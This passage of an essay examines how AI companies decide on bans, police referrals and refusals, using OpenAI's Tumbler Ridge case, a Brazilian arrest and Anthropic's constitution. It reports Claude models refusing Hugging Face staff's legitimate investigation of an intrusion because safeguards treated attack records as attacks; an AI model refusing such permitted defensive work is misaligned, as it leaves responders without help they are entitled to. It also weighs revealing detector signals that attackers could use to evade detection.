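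In a letter to Canadian ministers that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria so that staff can report someone who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the account under the new criteria.

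O'Leary dated this work to the previous several months, so some of it may have come before the shooting. The letter does not mention any review of older bans under the new criteria. A company that lowers its threshold for warning the police should also reconsider the people it banned under the old threshold, because they may still be dangerous.

The user had a second ChatGPT account despite the ban. OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders had missed it, and the company discovered it after the police released the attacker's name.

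Relatives of victims sued OpenAI in California, and witnesses to the attack later filed another 30 lawsuits, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province also sued, arguing that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack, Owen reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026).

The decision not to report had a terrible result, but the killings alone don't show that the reviewers misjudged the evidence, just as proof that Mara is harmless doesn't show that her score was wrong. To judge the decision on what OpenAI knew in June 2025, someone would have to read the conversations and find out how many users who wrote similar things later became violent.

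Outsiders have had trouble getting even the conversations. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that OpenAI refused to give them to the provincial government. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents for an investigation, and the company has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

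### Missed threats and wrongly reported users

The argument for reporting more people is that a missed attack can kill many people, while an unnecessary report may lead only to an unpleasant conversation with a police officer. Suppose OpenAI bans 1,000 people for violent messages that fall short of its criteria for a report, and one of them will go on to kill. If the police would have a one in four chance of preventing that attack after a report, then reporting all 1,000 is worthwhile if an attack is more than about 4,000 times as bad as an unnecessary report. Many people would agree that it is if the report led only to a conversation.

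A company's report to law enforcement can lead to detention. In 2026, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who had discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI informed the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested him in June. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that he spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. If 999 harmless people were each held for 54 days for a one in four chance of preventing one attack, they would spend a total of about 148 years in custody.

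It isn't clear whether the farmer was harmless. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries a BBC report in Ukrainian, reports that police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose at his home. A police official said the search had confirmed everything the company reported. The man denies that he meant to harm his son, and prosecutors had not charged him when the report appeared.

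The search results fit more than one explanation. Investigators thought the noose could point to a plan for suicide, and a suicidal man who would never hurt his child might own one. The farmer had also written that he wanted to understand where his desire to kill came from. That is alarming, but someone looking for help might write the same thing.

The farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could change the meaning of a message, for example by showing that it answered a question or continued a story. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026), from the BBC's Brazilian service, cites experts who also stressed the importance of examining the whole conversation.

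Even the full conversation might not settle whether the report was right, because the police stepped in before the date on which they feared an attack. The record would be the same, an arrest and no killing, whether the police stopped him from killing his son or he would never have done it.

The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's claim that its reports disrupt violent plots. The company made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, but Rijo points out that it didn't disclose how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a first safety report for early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). A count of referrals alone would not show whether OpenAI reports too many or too few people.

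An overseer could follow up on users whom OpenAI flagged for violence but didn't report, and count how many later committed a violent crime. The overseer would need to protect those users' privacy carefully. The sample would also have to be large, because if one in 1,000 of these users commits a violent crime, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including nobody who does.

For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Reports of illegal images concern existing material that an investigator can examine, whereas a report of possible violence is usually a forecast. The far smaller number of referrals for possible violence therefore doesn't show that the company is too reluctant to make them.

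More reporting could also make each report less useful. Police who get fifty warnings a week can't investigate each one as thoroughly as they could with five. And people who fear a police visit may stop describing violent thoughts to a chatbot, including some who would have taken its advice to seek help.

A mistaken report to the police is also harder to undo than a mistaken ban. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) promises to review appeals against enforcement decisions but describes no equivalent for police reports. OpenAI can restore an account, as it did for log4j, but it can't take back the information the police already have.

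These arguments support different thresholds for different actions. OpenAI had a higher threshold for referring a user to the police than for banning an account, and the Tumbler Ridge account met only the threshold for a ban. A company could take other steps between a ban and a referral, such as a closer investigation by experts in violence, which OpenAI now uses for its most serious cases. The police can also respond in stages, and a welfare visit requires much less evidence than an arrest.

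### Suspicion inside a conversation

A chatbot has to decide how to answer before any reviewer can look at an account, usually without knowing who is asking. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in that context and choose the response that would be best across all of them.

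Suppose 1,000 people ask how a well-known piece of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) encrypts those files. Of these, 980 are students or defenders who each gain 1 unit of benefit from an answer, and 20 are attackers who each use it to do 10 units of harm. Answering everyone does 980 units of good and 200 of harm, so Claude should answer. If the answer instead let each attacker do 1,000 units of harm, Claude should refuse, even though 98% of the people asking would still be honest.

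Under this approach, Claude chooses one response for everyone who sends a given message, so it can refuse someone it believes is probably honest. The constitution also warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence. But if someone states a plan to hurt a particular person, that changes who could plausibly be sending the message, and Claude can refuse help it would normally give.

The reference class problem remains because someone has to decide who the plausible senders are. The people who ask about a drug's lethal dose on a hospital's internal system are different from those who ask the same question on a public website.

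OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for one subject, past mass attacks. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about them, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (quoted in Constantin). A historian of these attacks loses detail they would have used well, but OpenAI hasn't accused them of anything.

Blanket refusals hurt honest people with unusual needs. Suppose 1,000 people ask for working ransomware adapted to a particular hospital's network, and 30 of them are testers the hospital has hired. Refusing all 1,000 is clearly the right policy, but it denies the 30 testers something they are entitled to build. Testers also have weaker grounds to object when the policy works well for everyone else.

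The testers could explain themselves, but anyone can type the same explanation. If 90% of testers and 60% of attackers claim to have the hospital's permission, testers make up 4.4% of the people who make the claim, up from 3% of the whole group. Because so many attackers also make the claim, it is hardly a reason to change the answer.

A system that checks users before they can ask is more helpful because it changes who is likely to be sending a request to Claude or ChatGPT. If a hospital gives access only to its own security team, nearly everyone who sends a request there has permission. This makes a programme such as Daybreak valuable to honest specialists, and OpenAI's lack of an appeal for those it rejects more serious.

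Refusals can also hinder people responding to an attack. 新智元 describes how staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in by one of OpenAI's internal models. They first tried two Claude models, which refused many requests because their safeguards treated studying attack records as an attack. The staff then used an open model on their own machines to reconstruct about 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

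A person refused in this way has little to contest, because there may be no file or finding about her to challenge. She can argue that the company is wrong about who sends such messages, or that it exaggerates the harm an answer could do. Both are objections to the policy, and she would need information about other users to prove the first.

Judging each message separately is also less safe, because a plan may become visible only over many conversations, so OpenAI also looks for patterns over time. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would become able to end a chat that shows a fixation on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such endings. In pausing an account, the company would again be judging the person, and a crime novelist with several ended chats would need a way to explain them.

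### How much to tell someone who may be lying

A company that restricts a user has to decide how much of its reasoning to reveal. Harmless users can't answer the accusation without knowing some of that reasoning, but revealing all of it would show malicious users how the company found them.

OpenAI told log4j only that the account had been used for "cyber abuse". A more useful notice would have identified the work, such as the analysis of a television on certain dates. The researcher could then have shown that the television was theirs. An attacker who got a similar notice would learn which work the company had noticed, but not how.

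This suggests a distinction between facts about the user's conduct and facts about the detector. Facts about conduct include the rule the company thinks the user broke and the requests it attributes to them. Mara needs these to discover that some of the requests came from a colleague. Facts about the detector include the signals it uses and the weight of each. These could also help her, but any attacker could use them to avoid detection.

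Whether giving more detailed reasons does more good than harm depends on how much harm malicious users do when they return. In the example with 10,890 flags, suppose that detailed reasons raise the share of harmless users who win an appeal from 40% to 70%, which restores access for another 2,997 of them. Suppose the reasons also help 45 of the 900 malicious users to return. If each of those 45 does as much harm as 19 wrongful restrictions, the total harm equals 855 wrongful restrictions, which is less than the 2,997 reversed, so the company should give the reasons. If each does as much harm as 1,000 wrongful restrictions, the total is 45,000 and the company should not give them.

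The calculation counts only malicious users who appeal successfully. Some may tell others what they learn, which strengthens the case for keeping secret how the detector works but doesn't justify withholding the rule or the dates.

A reviewer can also ask the user for the relevant facts without revealing what made the account suspicious. In Mara's case, the reviewer could ask what she was working on and who had authorised it, then confirm her answer with her client through contact details found independently. Attackers can invent a client more easily than they can produce one who answers the reviewer's call.

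If evidence is too sensitive to share with the user, the company could let an independent examiner see the whole file, as European courts and data protection authorities can inspect trade secrets. The examiner could catch a miscalculated score or a misread conversation. But they couldn't ask Mara about a detail without revealing it, so they might miss an innocent explanation only she could give.

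A company could safely publish how often it reverses bans for each broad type of violation. This would show whether researchers should expect mistakes, and it wouldn't describe any detection signal. Anthropic's appeal totals don't include this breakdown.

Secrecy is easiest to defend before the police act, because a warning could lead a dangerous person to destroy evidence or attack sooner. That reason no longer applies after an arrest. The Brazilian farmer already knows what he wrote, and giving his lawyer ChatGPT's replies would reveal nothing about how OpenAI noticed him.
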